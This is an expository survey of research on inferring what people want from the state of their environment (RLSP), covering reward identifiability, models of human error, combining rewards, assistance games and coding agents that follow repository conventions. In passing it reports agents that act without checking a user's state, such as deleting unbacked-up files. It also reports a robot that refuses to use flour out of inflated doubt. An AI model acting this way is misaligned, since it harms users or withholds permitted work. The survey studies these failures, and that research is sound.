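In these runs, the task description told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the results show that agents can find a convention, but not that they would look for one unprompted. The follow-up in four open-source projects is better evidence that they would, because the agents received no guidance about the choice. They followed the local style of error handling in all 945 successful runs that the researchers could classify, and the local response format in 85% of the 417 successful runs.

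Giving nearby code more weight is reasonable when inferring what its maintainers want, but another result is harder to defend. In one setting, an agent followed a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the file that lists tasks, but never followed two examples in the other local files. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why that file had so much influence. Listing tasks, like the new function, only reads data, so the agent may have used the most similar file as a template. That is a good way to write matching code, but it ignores most of the evidence about what the developers prefer.

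He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, treat a convention as a hypothesis to test. Their system, RepoNorm, found that two functions in Jinja, a tool for generating text from templates, return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. It formed the hypothesis that every function that reduces a list to one value does the same, then checked the others. Three more did, but the function for sums returns its starting value, normally zero, and the one for joining text returns an empty string. RepoNorm therefore narrowed the rule to functions that pick one element from a list. It did not count two of the supporting functions as independent evidence because they share a helper, and copies of one decision are weaker evidence of a developer's preferences than separate decisions that agree.

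He and colleagues tested the resulting guidance with three models on 121 tasks. For norms that the task description did not mention, average compliance rose from 52% to 61%, from 50% to 56% and from 43% to 50%. The gains came mostly from tests, documentation and similar duties. Contribution guides often state these duties outright, and RepoNorm reads those guides, and sometimes the record of past changes, as well as the code. Compliance with norms about how the code behaves did not change reliably. The figures are therefore weak evidence that agents benefit from norms that only the code reveals. RepoNorm also gets some norms wrong, with a precision of 86% in a sample.

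Some unstated preferences are prohibitions. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone, using 205 scenarios in which the literal request leaves out something important. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The test was hard partly by design, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed. The models date from early 2026 or before.

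The phone's state differs from the vase in Alice's room because it shows the agent which files lack a backup, but the knowledge that people hate losing such files comes from elsewhere. The agent also has to find the relevant part of the state, whereas RLSP is given all of s_0. One common failure among these agents was acting without checking the calendar or the current settings.

A setting can be evidence of what the user wants. In one scenario, two colleagues want to share a pair of earphones to listen to a podcast, and the phone's sound balance is set far to the right. To pass, the agent has to centre it so that both can hear. But people seldom move the balance that far by accident, and the owner may have done so because of a hearing problem. An agent that treated the setting as evidence would centre it for the podcast and restore it afterwards, although the scoring does not require the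 agent to restore it.

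## The assumptions and what happens when they fail

An observer can infer little from a single state without background knowledge, so RLSP must be given the dynamics and the relevant features. It also assumes that Alice is one Boltzmann-rational person with fixed preferences, whose plans end at the moment of observation. Shah and colleagues call known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic, but argue that a method with only one state needs them. If an assumption is false, RLSP still returns a reward, and the designer can't tell from that reward that anything is wrong.

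### Knowing how the world works

A robot with the wrong model of the dynamics may attribute to Alice things that happened by themselves. Suppose it can tell a dusty vase from a clean one but doesn't know that dust settles. It can then explain a dusty vase only by supposing that Alice put the dust there. If it assumes that a person who likes dust would do this with probability 0.5, and an indifferent person with probability 0.01, the dusty vase favours the hypothesis that Alice likes dust by 50 to 1. A robot that knew dust settles would expect a dusty vase in either case, unless Alice had wiped it. If Alice would never wipe the vase if she liked dust, and would leave it alone 90% of the time if she were indifferent, the odds are only about 1.1 to 1.

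Without knowing the dynamics, the robot could only look for regularities in the state. If it saw many intact vases and no broken ones, it might sensibly try to keep vases intact. But most cliffs have no warning signs, so by the same rule it might stop people from putting signs up. A robot that knows the dynamics can tell the two cases apart. Vases in a busy house stay whole only if people take care, whereas a cliff has no sign until somebody makes the effort to put one there.

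The robot can't learn the dynamics from one state, so Shah and colleagues suggest that it learn them while it acts and revise the inferred preferences as its model improves. For example, if it noticed dust on a shelf that nobody had touched, it might stop believing that Alice likes dusty vases. This works less well for irreversible changes, because the robot may break a vase before it learns that vases don't mend.

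### Choosing what to measure

Features keep the robot from inferring a reward for s_0 alone, but they also limit the explanations it can consider. Suppose it has a feature for standing in the middle of the room, where the vase is, and none for broken vases. In every history that ends with an intact vase, Alice has kept off the vase's square. She therefore takes fewer steps in the middle of the room in these histories than she would if she were indifferent, and RLSP infers that she dislikes being there. The robot will then avoid the middle of the room too, which protects the vase there but wouldn't protect it if somebody moved it to the hall.

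A feature missing from the reward matters more the harder the robot optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some of the features a person cares about can lead to a policy that is arbitrarily bad for that person (cited in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

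The dynamics are facts about the world and don't depend on anyone's values. Features are harder to classify. In 2019 Shah thought some ways of dividing up the world seemed so natural that a capable system would probably find them, but was unsure whether they seemed natural only because people use them.

Deep RLSP gives some support to the second view, since Lindner and Shah had to keep the purple door as a hand-written feature. The door matters because somebody wants to go there, so a designer who lists it as a feature has already given the robot information about people's goals. An autoencoder is also a poor guide to what matters to people, because it learns whatever helps to reconstruct a state. A hairline crack in an heirloom barely changes a picture of the room, but the owner may mind it more than having every wall repainted.

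### Plans that continue after the observation

If the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, it finds her living room full of boxes that took hours to pack. RLSP models her as planning only up to the robot's arrival, so it can't explain the packing by the next day's move, and the robot infers that she likes having boxes in her living room.

Shah later said there was no good reason for this assumption. The team had taken it from maximum causal entropy methods, where it is more reasonable because the data are complete demonstrations. They noticed the mistake only when the project was nearly finished, and the existing version worked well enough that they did not redo it.

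The obvious remedy is to let the modelled Alice plan beyond s_0, much as the snapshot sampler lets a journey continue past the observed state. Moving house then becomes a possible explanation for the boxes, but not necessarily the most likely one. Suppose one household in 1,000 likes living among boxes, while one in ten moves each year and has packed boxes out for a week beforehand. On a random day, about 1.9 households in 1,000 are about to move, so a move is only about twice as likely as a liking for boxes. The robot would need a realistic prior on how many people like living among boxes, or a second clue such as a removal van in Alice's calendar.

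### Mistakes and hidden reasons

Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. RLSP would infer that he hardly minds the mess, since he could have cleaned it and didn't. But Bob may be making the best use of his time, given a deadline that the robot doesn't know about.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study the same problem in recorded decisions, such as those in healthcare. If the records lack something the decision-maker knew at the time, a nearly optimal choice can look poor, and the learned reward may be misleading. Their method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the choices appear optimal. In Bob's case, the change might be to add a deadline. But a bad back or a broken vacuum cleaner would explain the mess equally well, and a single look at the room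 doesn't show which explanation is right.

People also make mistakes. The Boltzmann model allows for these but treats each one as independent of the others. Suppose Alice wants to water her plant every evening but is always too tired to remember, and she has now missed 20 evenings in a row. If watering the plant were worth one point to her, the model would give her a 27% chance of skipping it on any one evening. Skipping all 20 would then be about 240,000 times less likely than if she didn't care about the plant. The robot would conclude that she doesn't care, or even that she wants the plant to die. Shah made the general point in an interview with Daniel Filan that when people make systematic mistakes, a Boltzmann model can only explain the result by attributing to them some reason for wanting it.

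A more specific model of the person can help:

- *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who overlook things. For comparison, it fits a standard method that assumes unlimited attention to simulated behaviour among cones, parked cars and patches of ice. That method can account for a person who crosses the ice only by adjusting the noise, the discounting or a bonus for being on ice.
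- *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory, which would suit Alice and her plant. It still assumes that both the person and the observer know the dynamics.

Both remedies require the designer to know roughly which weakness to look for. They also rely on observing behaviour over time, where forgetting leaves a recognisable pattern, but the dry plant alone looks the same whether Alice forgot it or ignored it.

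### Several people, and people who change

Alice likes the house at 18°C and her flatmate likes it at 22°C, so they leave the thermostat at 20°C. A robot that assumes a single occupant will infer that this person likes 20°C, which neither of them does. If the flatmate moves out, the robot will keep the house at 20°C even though Alice no longer needs to compromise. Lindner and Shah acknowledge this limitation and think it will probably take new algorithms to handle the constraints that people in a shared place impose on each other's actions.

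An object can also outlast the preference that led someone to acquire it. Alice may have bought an exercise bike in January, used it for two weeks and lost interest. The bike is still evidence, but of an old preference. A longer horizon gives the robot more evidence of restraint, as in the vase example, but makes it less plausible that Alice wanted the same things throughout.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops the assumption of a fixed policy and tries to infer the reward of someone who is still learning how to get what they want. Some earlier work also allowed for learning, but it relied on stronger assumptions about the learner and was designed only to assist the person, not to infer the reward. Someone observing a learner over time can see their behaviour improve, but a robot that sees only one state has no earlier behaviour for comparison, so it can't tell a settled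 habit from a first attempt.

### Conditions that nobody arranged

Some of the things people most depend on did not come about through anyone's efforts. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People evolved to breathe the existing air, so nobody had to make it suitable. The atmosphere suits us in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer that we want to breathe.

The robot might even infer the opposite of what people want. For example, human activity has raised carbon dioxide levels, so a robot with a feature for carbon dioxide but none for heating or travel might conclude that people prefer more of it. By contrast, nobody can affect quasars, so they would be the same whatever reward people had, and the robot correctly learns nothing about people's preferences for them.

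Shah and colleagues think the problem has limited relevance to household robots but could be important for more capable systems. It can still arise in a house, however. Alice may love the morning light in her kitchen without ever having done anything to produce it. A robot looking for signs of her effort would find none, and might stack the shopping in front of the window. It could learn her preference only from another kind of evidence, such as what she says when asked.

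### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Even if every assumption holds and the robot has unlimited recordings of Alice instead of one state, it still can't identify her reward completely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what remains uncertain. It proves that, for rewards R(s, a, s') that depend on the state, the action and the next state, two rewards produce the same policy in a Boltzmann-rational agent, or in the causal-entropy model that RLSP uses, exactly when they differ by a combination of two changes.

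*Potential shaping* adds a term that depends on where a step begins and ends:

R₂(s, a, s') = R₁(s, a, s') + γ · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Here Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the *discount factor*, the value of a reward one step away relative to the same reward now. If Φ rises towards the purple door, Alice gains points for each step closer and loses them when she steps away. Over a whole path the gains and losses cancel, leaving only a term that depends on where she started, so no plan becomes more attractive relative to the others.

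*S'-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Alice throws an apple at the basket and it goes in half the time. She might get 1 point for a throw that goes in and 0 for a miss, or the reverse. The average is 0.5 either way, so she is equally likely to throw. A step that can't happen can have any reward, because it doesn't affect the average.

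*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a known policy over a finite horizon:

r_t(s, a) = ln π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ · Σ P(s' | s, a) · ν_t+1(s'), summing over next states s'

Each choice of ν that is zero at the end gives a different reward but exactly the same behaviour. The paper narrows the choice by preferring rewards that seldom change over time or that combine only a few features. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) instead adds a normalisation that picks out one reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that the ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimator can't remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and adds that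 rewards can also differ freely wherever the person never goes.

RLSP's reward depends only on states, which removes most of this freedom. Two sets of weights then predict the same behaviour exactly when Alice's actions can't change the expected total difference between the two rewards. Changing the weight on quasars meets this condition, because Alice can't affect them. So does adding 5 to each of the weights on apples in the tree, in her hand and in the basket, if no new apples grow, because the total number of apples never changes.

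The final state is at least as ambiguous about the agent's reward as the trajectory that led to it, and it can be more ambiguous, as the carpet in Alice's room shows. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a data source inherits all of that source's ambiguity, and the observed state is the last entry in a trajectory. If two rewards give every trajectory the same probability, they also give the same probability to s_0, which is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that end there.

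For the same reason, the final state would add nothing to unlimited recordings of the behaviour that produced it. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources reduces ambiguity when each provides information the other lacks, but that most kinds of data are ambiguous in similar ways within one environment. Observing the person in several environments helps more. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if the environments' dynamics differ enough, a learned reward will transfer to new environments even if the observer has not fully identified it.

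Much of the ambiguity is harmless if the robot acts in the environment where it learned the reward. Skalse and Abate show that, under the causal-entropy model, all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy there in the same order, but that this guarantee disappears if the dynamics differ at all. A household robot in Alice's kitchen may not share her dynamics. For example, it may be tall enough to reach a top cupboard that she can't, but it can't learn from her behaviour what should happen to the glasses inside.

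### Why behaviour can't separate wishes from mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how Alice turns her wishes into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a *planner*, which takes a reward and produces a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer both p and R from it.

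This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. At least four explanations fit an Alice who always walks round the vase:

- She wants it intact and plans sensibly.
- She wants it broken and plans as badly as possible, always choosing the worst action for her goal.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this walk whatever her reward is.
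- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and always takes the action that pays most at once.

More observation doesn't help, since all four predict the same behaviour in every room. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, it can't rule out a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

They find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help to pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A short program can turn Alice's policy into either of the last two explanations, so both are close to the simplest possible. The second of these is only two minus signs longer than the first. A realistic account of a person is much longer, because it has to include the details of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social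 security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of their planning would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The first part of the argument is a proof, so it is hard to dispute. The claim that sensible explanations are complex is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it mainly with examples of how much people disagree about what is rational. But even if that claim were false, simplicity would still not distinguish the sensible explanation from its exact opposite.

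They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People presumably share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. RLSP avoids the problem by assuming from the outset that the planner is Boltzmann-rational, which rules out an Alice who is trying to break the vase and always failing.

Shah and three colleagues tried to learn the planner instead, in a separate 2019 paper that Shah discussed with Filan. They trained a neural network to represent the planner and inferred the rewards along with it, using simulated people with known biases. When they fitted both to the behaviour without further assumptions, the network reproduced the behaviour, but optimising the inferred rewards earned about zero on average, as optimising random rewards would have. They then tried adding one of two assumptions.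 The first was that people plan not too far from optimally, so they trained the network to plan optimally before fitting it to the behaviour. The second was that the true rewards are known for some of the tasks, so the network could learn the biases from those tasks and apply them to the rest.

Filan suggested getting known rewards by a method economists sometimes use, which is to pay experimental participants in lottery tickets, because two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does. Even so, the network needs data on the same planner in many tasks, and one room provides far less evidence than that.

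### When the model of Alice is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 they are almost unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward in place of the other loses little even in the worst case.

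Under the causal-entropy model, the robot can misjudge how noisy Alice's choices are and still rank policies correctly, because the error only multiplies her reward by a constant. The constant does matter if a designer then adds a specified reward, because it changes the relative weight of the two rewards. Misjudging the noise is the only error the model tolerates if the ranking has to be exactly right.

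The results for approximate rankings are more surprising. If the robot is even slightly wrong about the dynamics or the discount factor, Skalse and Abate can't guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose Alice plans with γ = 0.99, and the robot has inferred her true reward plus potential shaping, with Φ = 1,000 in one corner of the room and 0 elsewhere. The shaping terms cancel at Alice's discount factor, so they don't affect her choices. But if the robot plans with γ = 0.98, they no longer cancel, and it gets an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points for every step that ends in the corner. That would outweigh a true reward of 1 point per step at the purple door.

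These are worst cases. The example needs enormous rewards that cancel almost perfectly, which a prior favouring small weights should make unlikely. The theorem about dynamics relies on S'-redistribution, which is mostly unavailable when rewards depend only on states, so it doesn't apply directly to RLSP. RLSP has no discount factor either, although its assumed horizon plays a similar role and led to a wrong inference in the battery world. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in the observed policy can correspond to very different rewards, but they note that their proof concerns rewards close to zero. For example, an Alice who very slightly likes carpet and one who very slightly dislikes it both walk almost at random.

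Experiments suggest that ordinary errors are less damaging. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve. Similarly, in Freedman and colleagues' tests with wrong choice sets, the median loss was zero but the worst losses were severe. The theory shows that a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, but it does not show how often the difference matters.

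Researchers are also relaxing the assumption of a fixed discount factor, because many people don't discount this way. For example, many would take one chocolate today over two tomorrow, but would take two in 31 days over one in 30. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets a person's foresight vary with the state. It cites a 2025 paper in which Skalse and Abate extend their analysis of ambiguity to people who don't discount at a constant rate.

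### One state or years of recordings

The main alternative to RLSP for learning what people want on a large scale is to record many people for months or years and apply inverse reinforcement learning to the recordings. In 2019, Shah expected this to work significantly better than RLSP, even if RLSP could look further into the past, because the recordings contain so much more data. Shah also thought RLSP was much more fragile, since slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the list of possible actions would cause big errors in the inferred reward. This was a guess, and Shah added that both approaches would do badly. However, a robot might find RLSP's rewards harder to exploit, because they tend to favour leaving things as they are.

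The guess about fragility is plausible. A year of recordings would show dust settling on the vase while Alice was out, so the robot could correct its dynamics from the same data it used to infer her reward. It would also show her forgetting the plant and then being upset about it. The robot can't check its assumptions this way from a single state. The worst-case theorems also apply to recordings, so the two cases differ only in degree.

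Shah was not too worried about the need for known dynamics, because a powerful AI system should understand how the world works anyway. Later theory supports this view. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that can handle a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can recover from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything, and shows that less general agents also contain such a model.

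A predictive model may still lack information that the inference needs. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A robot that learned to carry trays may have a detailed model of balance that leaves out dust. The 2025 proof also assumes an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A room with a vase that can't be mended once it breaks doesn't meet that condition, and irreversible changes like this are the ones RLSP most needs its model to capture.

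## Using an inferred reward without freezing the world

Even with the right dynamics, the right features and a good model of Alice, a robot that optimises only the inferred reward will tend to leave everything where it is, because that reward usually rates s_0 highly. Shah calls this *status quo bias* in the 2020 dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. The bias is weaker when Alice's work is unfinished. In the apple world, the robot moved because a reward for each apple in the basket makes three apples better than two.

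Shah and Krasheninnikov describe chores as ways in which we want our house to differ from its present state. Suppose Alice leaves six dirty plates in the sink every evening, then buys a robot and asks it to wash up. RLSP would infer from the sink that she hardly minds dirty plates, just as it would misjudge Bob from his messy room. This inference conflicts with her request because people ask for help with what they haven't done themselves. The state is therefore least reliable about the tasks a robot is likely to get. It is a better guide to what should stay the same, which, as Shah points out, people also tend to forget to specify.

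### Adding the rewards, or starting from one of them

In the gridworld tests, the robot maximised a weighted sum, θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec. An alternative is to centre RLSP's Gaussian prior on θ_spec instead of zero and have the robot optimise the reward RLSP then returns.

Shah and colleagues explain that this method still contains the conflict, now in the prior, although using Bayes' rule makes it look more principled than a sum. Centring the prior on θ_spec assumes, before the robot looks at the room, that Alice's own reward is probably close to the one she gave the robot. But she gave the robot θ_spec to change a room she had already arranged, so the two rewards should differ in predictable ways. The robot can't use a prior that accounts for those differences, because without a high probability on θ_spec its final reward would give it no reason to do its job.

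The one-step vase example shows what goes wrong. Suppose Alice no longer likes the vase and asks the robot to smash it. Her request puts a weight of +1 on broken vases. With a standard Gaussian prior and λ = 1, the sum gives 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. With the prior centred on +1, RLSP returns only 0.40. Someone who wanted the vase broken would probably have broken it, so the intact vase now counts more heavily against the request, even though Alice is asking only because the vase is intact.

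The two methods are closely related. If σ is the standard deviation of the prior and λ = 1, their final weights satisfy

sum: θ_final = θ_spec + σ² · ∇ ln p(s_0 | θ_Alice)

centred prior: θ_final = θ_spec + σ² · ∇ ln p(s_0 | θ_final)

The two methods differ only in the weights at which they take the slope of the log-likelihood, so they should behave similarly unless the specified reward changes that slope a great deal. Shah and colleagues compared them in the vase room, the train world and the battery world. They varied σ; raising it acts like lowering λ, because a wider prior allows larger inferred weights. They also tried noisier robots, because a perfect planner switches abruptly between behaviours, which hides small differences. As expected, the methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that the sum was slightly more robust. The sum also works when the two rewards use different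 features.

A better-founded prior would treat the specified reward as evidence of what Alice wants. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes *inverse reward design*, which assumes that a designer tried a reward in some training environments and kept it because it produced good behaviour there. If those environments had no vases, a weight of zero on broken vases is no evidence of whether Alice minds them being broken, but the state of her house can provide some. In 2019, a reader suggested combining the two methods. Shah agreed that they would fit together but said the combination was hard to test. In the existing test worlds for inverse reward design, no person had shaped the environment to suit themselves.

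### Keeping the prohibitions and dropping the errands

Part of the conflict arises because θ_Alice mixes what Alice was doing with how she went about it. If she was on her way to the black door, a robot that adopts her whole reward will be drawn to the black door too. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting her reward into a task part and a frame part, θ_frame, which contains standing conditions such as not breaking vases. The robot would then optimise

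θ_frame + λ · θ_spec

It is difficult to separate the frame, meaning what Alice wants preserved whatever she is doing, from the goals of a particular errand. "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" proposes modelling Alice as pursuing several subgoals, or the house as the work of several people with different goals. Preferences common to all the errands then belong to the frame. This doesn't work for a room that Alice has crossed only once, because there is no second errand to compare with the first.

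*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides rewards in much the same way, into a task part and an environment part. But the boundary isn't always clear. Keeping the toy train running preserves an existing condition, like keeping a vase whole, but it requires somebody to fetch a battery.

### When the two rewards disagree

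Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that has to book a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest one, but she has usually booked cheap ones. The options cost $1, $2, $6 and $9, and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. Her words suggest weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, which favour the $9 flight. Her past bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour, which favour the $1 flight. Adding the two rewards gives −10 per dollar and −10 per hour, which favours the $2 flight. That flight is not the best choice under either reward alone, so the assistant would do better to ask her.

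Multiplying likelihoods doesn't help if one source relies on a wrong model of Alice. Suppose one source gives an estimate of +3 for a weight and the other gives −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their product is a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The robot is now more certain than it would be with either source alone, and it gives a weight of 3 or more a probability of about 1 in 90,000.

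Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates agents that pursue each of the two rewards, mixes the resulting trajectories in random proportions, and infers a reward that would explain each mixture. They prove that pursuing any of these inferred rewards earns Alice, on average, at least as much as pursuing the worse of the two originals. Because MIRD mixes behaviours instead of weights, a reward with large numbers is less likely to dominate one with small numbers. This matters for RLSP, which inferred a weight of only about 0.1 on cakes in a test kitchen that already contained one, compared with a handwritten weight of 1.

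A robot with a range of possible rewards can start a job and pause where the rewards call for different actions. It chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a)

Impact(s, a) = average over r of max(Q_r(s, nothing) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

Here r is one of the possible rewards, and λ now sets the size of the penalty. The impact is the average amount by which action a would reduce what the robot could still achieve, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to each action as the robot chooses it rather than to the whole plan, so the robot can begin a plan whose last step is irreversible and stop before taking it.

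In the test kitchen, flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or avocado toast. When one reward favoured cake and the other favoured toast more strongly, the robot should have made dough and then stopped. When it used the sum of the two rewards, it always went on to make toast. MIRD and a variant of it made this mistake least often, though they sometimes led the robot to do nothing.

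Which rewards the range should include is partly a matter of judgement. In another test, both rewards also gave pasta a small weight, too small in either case to make a robot cook it. With MIRD, the robot made dough and gave up the option of pasta. With the variant, which also combines the two rewards feature by feature, it kept the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count either answer as right, depending on whether one trusts the behaviour the two rewards share.

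Only one of these tests used a reward that RLSP had inferred, and in that test both rewards favored baking another cake. The robot baked it under every method except one that multiplied Gaussians as above. That method left a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, so the robot refused to use the flour. The tests therefore show how to handle conflicting rewards in a small kitchen, but not how well any method resolves a conflict between a request and an inferred reward.

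The obvious way to settle such a conflict is to ask Alice, and Shah and colleagues suggest that this may be better than combining the rewards. Lindner and colleagues cite work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an AI system chooses the most informative questions to ask a person about which features it may change. But questions take up Alice's time, and a robot baking a cake shouldn't interrupt her to ask what colour she would like the walls. The state can help the robot decide which questions are worth asking. If every vase in a busy house is whole, the robot should ask before carrying out a request that would break one.

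### Serving a reward that only Alice knows

The methods so far compromise between two finished rewards. Shah's dissertation instead has the robot maximise a single reward that only the human knows, which gives the robot a reason to learn from any available evidence, including the state. Researchers call this setup an *assistance game*. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier names for it were "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

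In the formal version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the game begins with a joint distribution over states and goals, P_0(s_0, θ). Both players see the state, but only the human sees θ. The robot's first belief is therefore

b(θ) = P_0(s_0, θ) / Σ P_0(s_0, θ'), summing over all goals θ'

If Alice's goals shaped the house, P_0(s_0, θ) is p(s_0 | θ) · p(θ), and the first factor is the likelihood that RLSP computes. What the robot infers from the state becomes its prior for everything that follows. When Alice then takes an action a, which may be a request, the robot updates its belief:

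new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a | s, θ)

where π_H is Alice's policy.

In the dirty plates example, to use invented numbers, the full sink might make the odds 4 to 1 that Alice doesn't mind them. If she is 100 times more likely to ask for the plates to be washed when she minds them than when she doesn't, her request changes the odds to 25 to 1 that she minds. The robot keeps what it inferred about the vase, because the request has no bearing on vases. If the robot used a weighted sum instead, the evidence from the sink would still count against washing the plates.

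A more detailed hypothesis explains both the sink and the request. Alice may dislike dirty plates by 1 point and washing them by 2, so she leaves them for a robot whose work requires no effort from her. RLSP could infer this only if one of its features tracked her effort.

In an assistance game, the robot also asks questions when asking raises the expected reward. Suppose it is 80% sure that Alice wants the vase smashed. Smashing the vase earns 1 point if she does and −10 if she doesn't, which averages 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 points, and leaving it alone earns 0. If asking a question reduces the reward by 0.1 points, then asking first and smashing the vase only if she says yes earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points on average.

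The weak point is the model of Alice's policy. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that the update depends on her entire policy, because what an action reveals depends on what she would have done with other goals. This also applies to what she leaves out. Her silence about the vase would mean that she didn't care about it if she always mentioned the things she wanted to protect, but it means very little if she often forgets. A robot that overestimated her thoroughness could disregard the evidence of the intact vase, which it needs when she forgets. The formal game also assumes that both players know P_0, so Alice would have to know what a robot could infer from her house.

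Research on assistance games now covers problems far larger than the vase room. *AssistanceZero* reports that most earlier experiments had about ten possible rewards or fewer, while its own work uses about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, but its assistant sees only the human's actions, so it can't learn from the state of a room.

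*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids the conflict by having the robot increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly how much her actions can influence the future. Because the robot doesn't infer a reward, it has no status quo bias, but it also cannot tell a vase that Alice loves from one she is sick of.

A practical objection to the whole approach is that the AI system itself would have to stay uncertain about what people want. Developers build the most capable systems by training large neural networks, and writing down an assistance game doesn't ensure that the trained network will stay uncertain.

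### What the inference is for

Impact penalties also favour the status quo, and the gridworld tests compared RLSP with two of them, so readers could easily take RLSP for a replacement for such penalties. Shah discussed the relationship in one of two posts listed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019). An ideal penalty would prevent catastrophes, leave the system free to do useful work and need no knowledge of human values. Shah thought it very hard to get all three. For example, Shah worried that a heavy relative reachability penalty would block useful work, a light one would allow catastrophes, and one in between would do some of both.

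Inference from states relies on knowledge of values, so it can permit changes that people want. It is not designed to prevent catastrophes.

A commenter found the comparison confusing for that reason, and asked which part of a system that used RLSP would prevent catastrophe, if that is the main point of impact penalties. Shah conceded the point, replying that this depended more on the rest of the system. If forced to answer, Shah would make RLSP part of an AI that follows human norms and so does nothing too extreme, but RLSP would not solve the theoretical problems of building one. Shah thought the observation behind RLSP was important but could not explain how it would lead to solving AI safety.

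Shah had already ruled out using the inferred reward as a utility function for an AI to maximise. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan people once discussed to do this with a reward inferred from a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet. One reason for ruling this out is that a system without a good model of human mistakes can't do better than the people it learns from, so for the most part it should leave things as they are. Shah's aim was to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about what people want without asking more of them.

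Another commenter wondered whether the robot needed to simulate the past. Ordered things are usually someone's work, so the robot could avoid creating disorder instead. Shah objected that almost everything people want done is also irreversible or adds to disorder. The commenter had also pointed out that a cluttered desk may seem orderly to its owner, who would be annoyed to find it tidied.

By 2021, the two sides held similar views on the role of values. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure of impact probably can't be independent of values. For example, a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but not if it is special in some way, and only human preferences distinguish the two cases. Similarly, Lindner and colleagues argue that a robot moving around may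 change the weather slightly, which nobody minds, but a penalty has to treat causing a hurricane differently.

Krakovna suggested building preferences into the penalty, through the features it uses or the weight it gives to each reachable state. A penalty built this way has much in common with θ_frame. Krakovna still thought a separate low-impact term might make the resulting reward easier for people to interpret.

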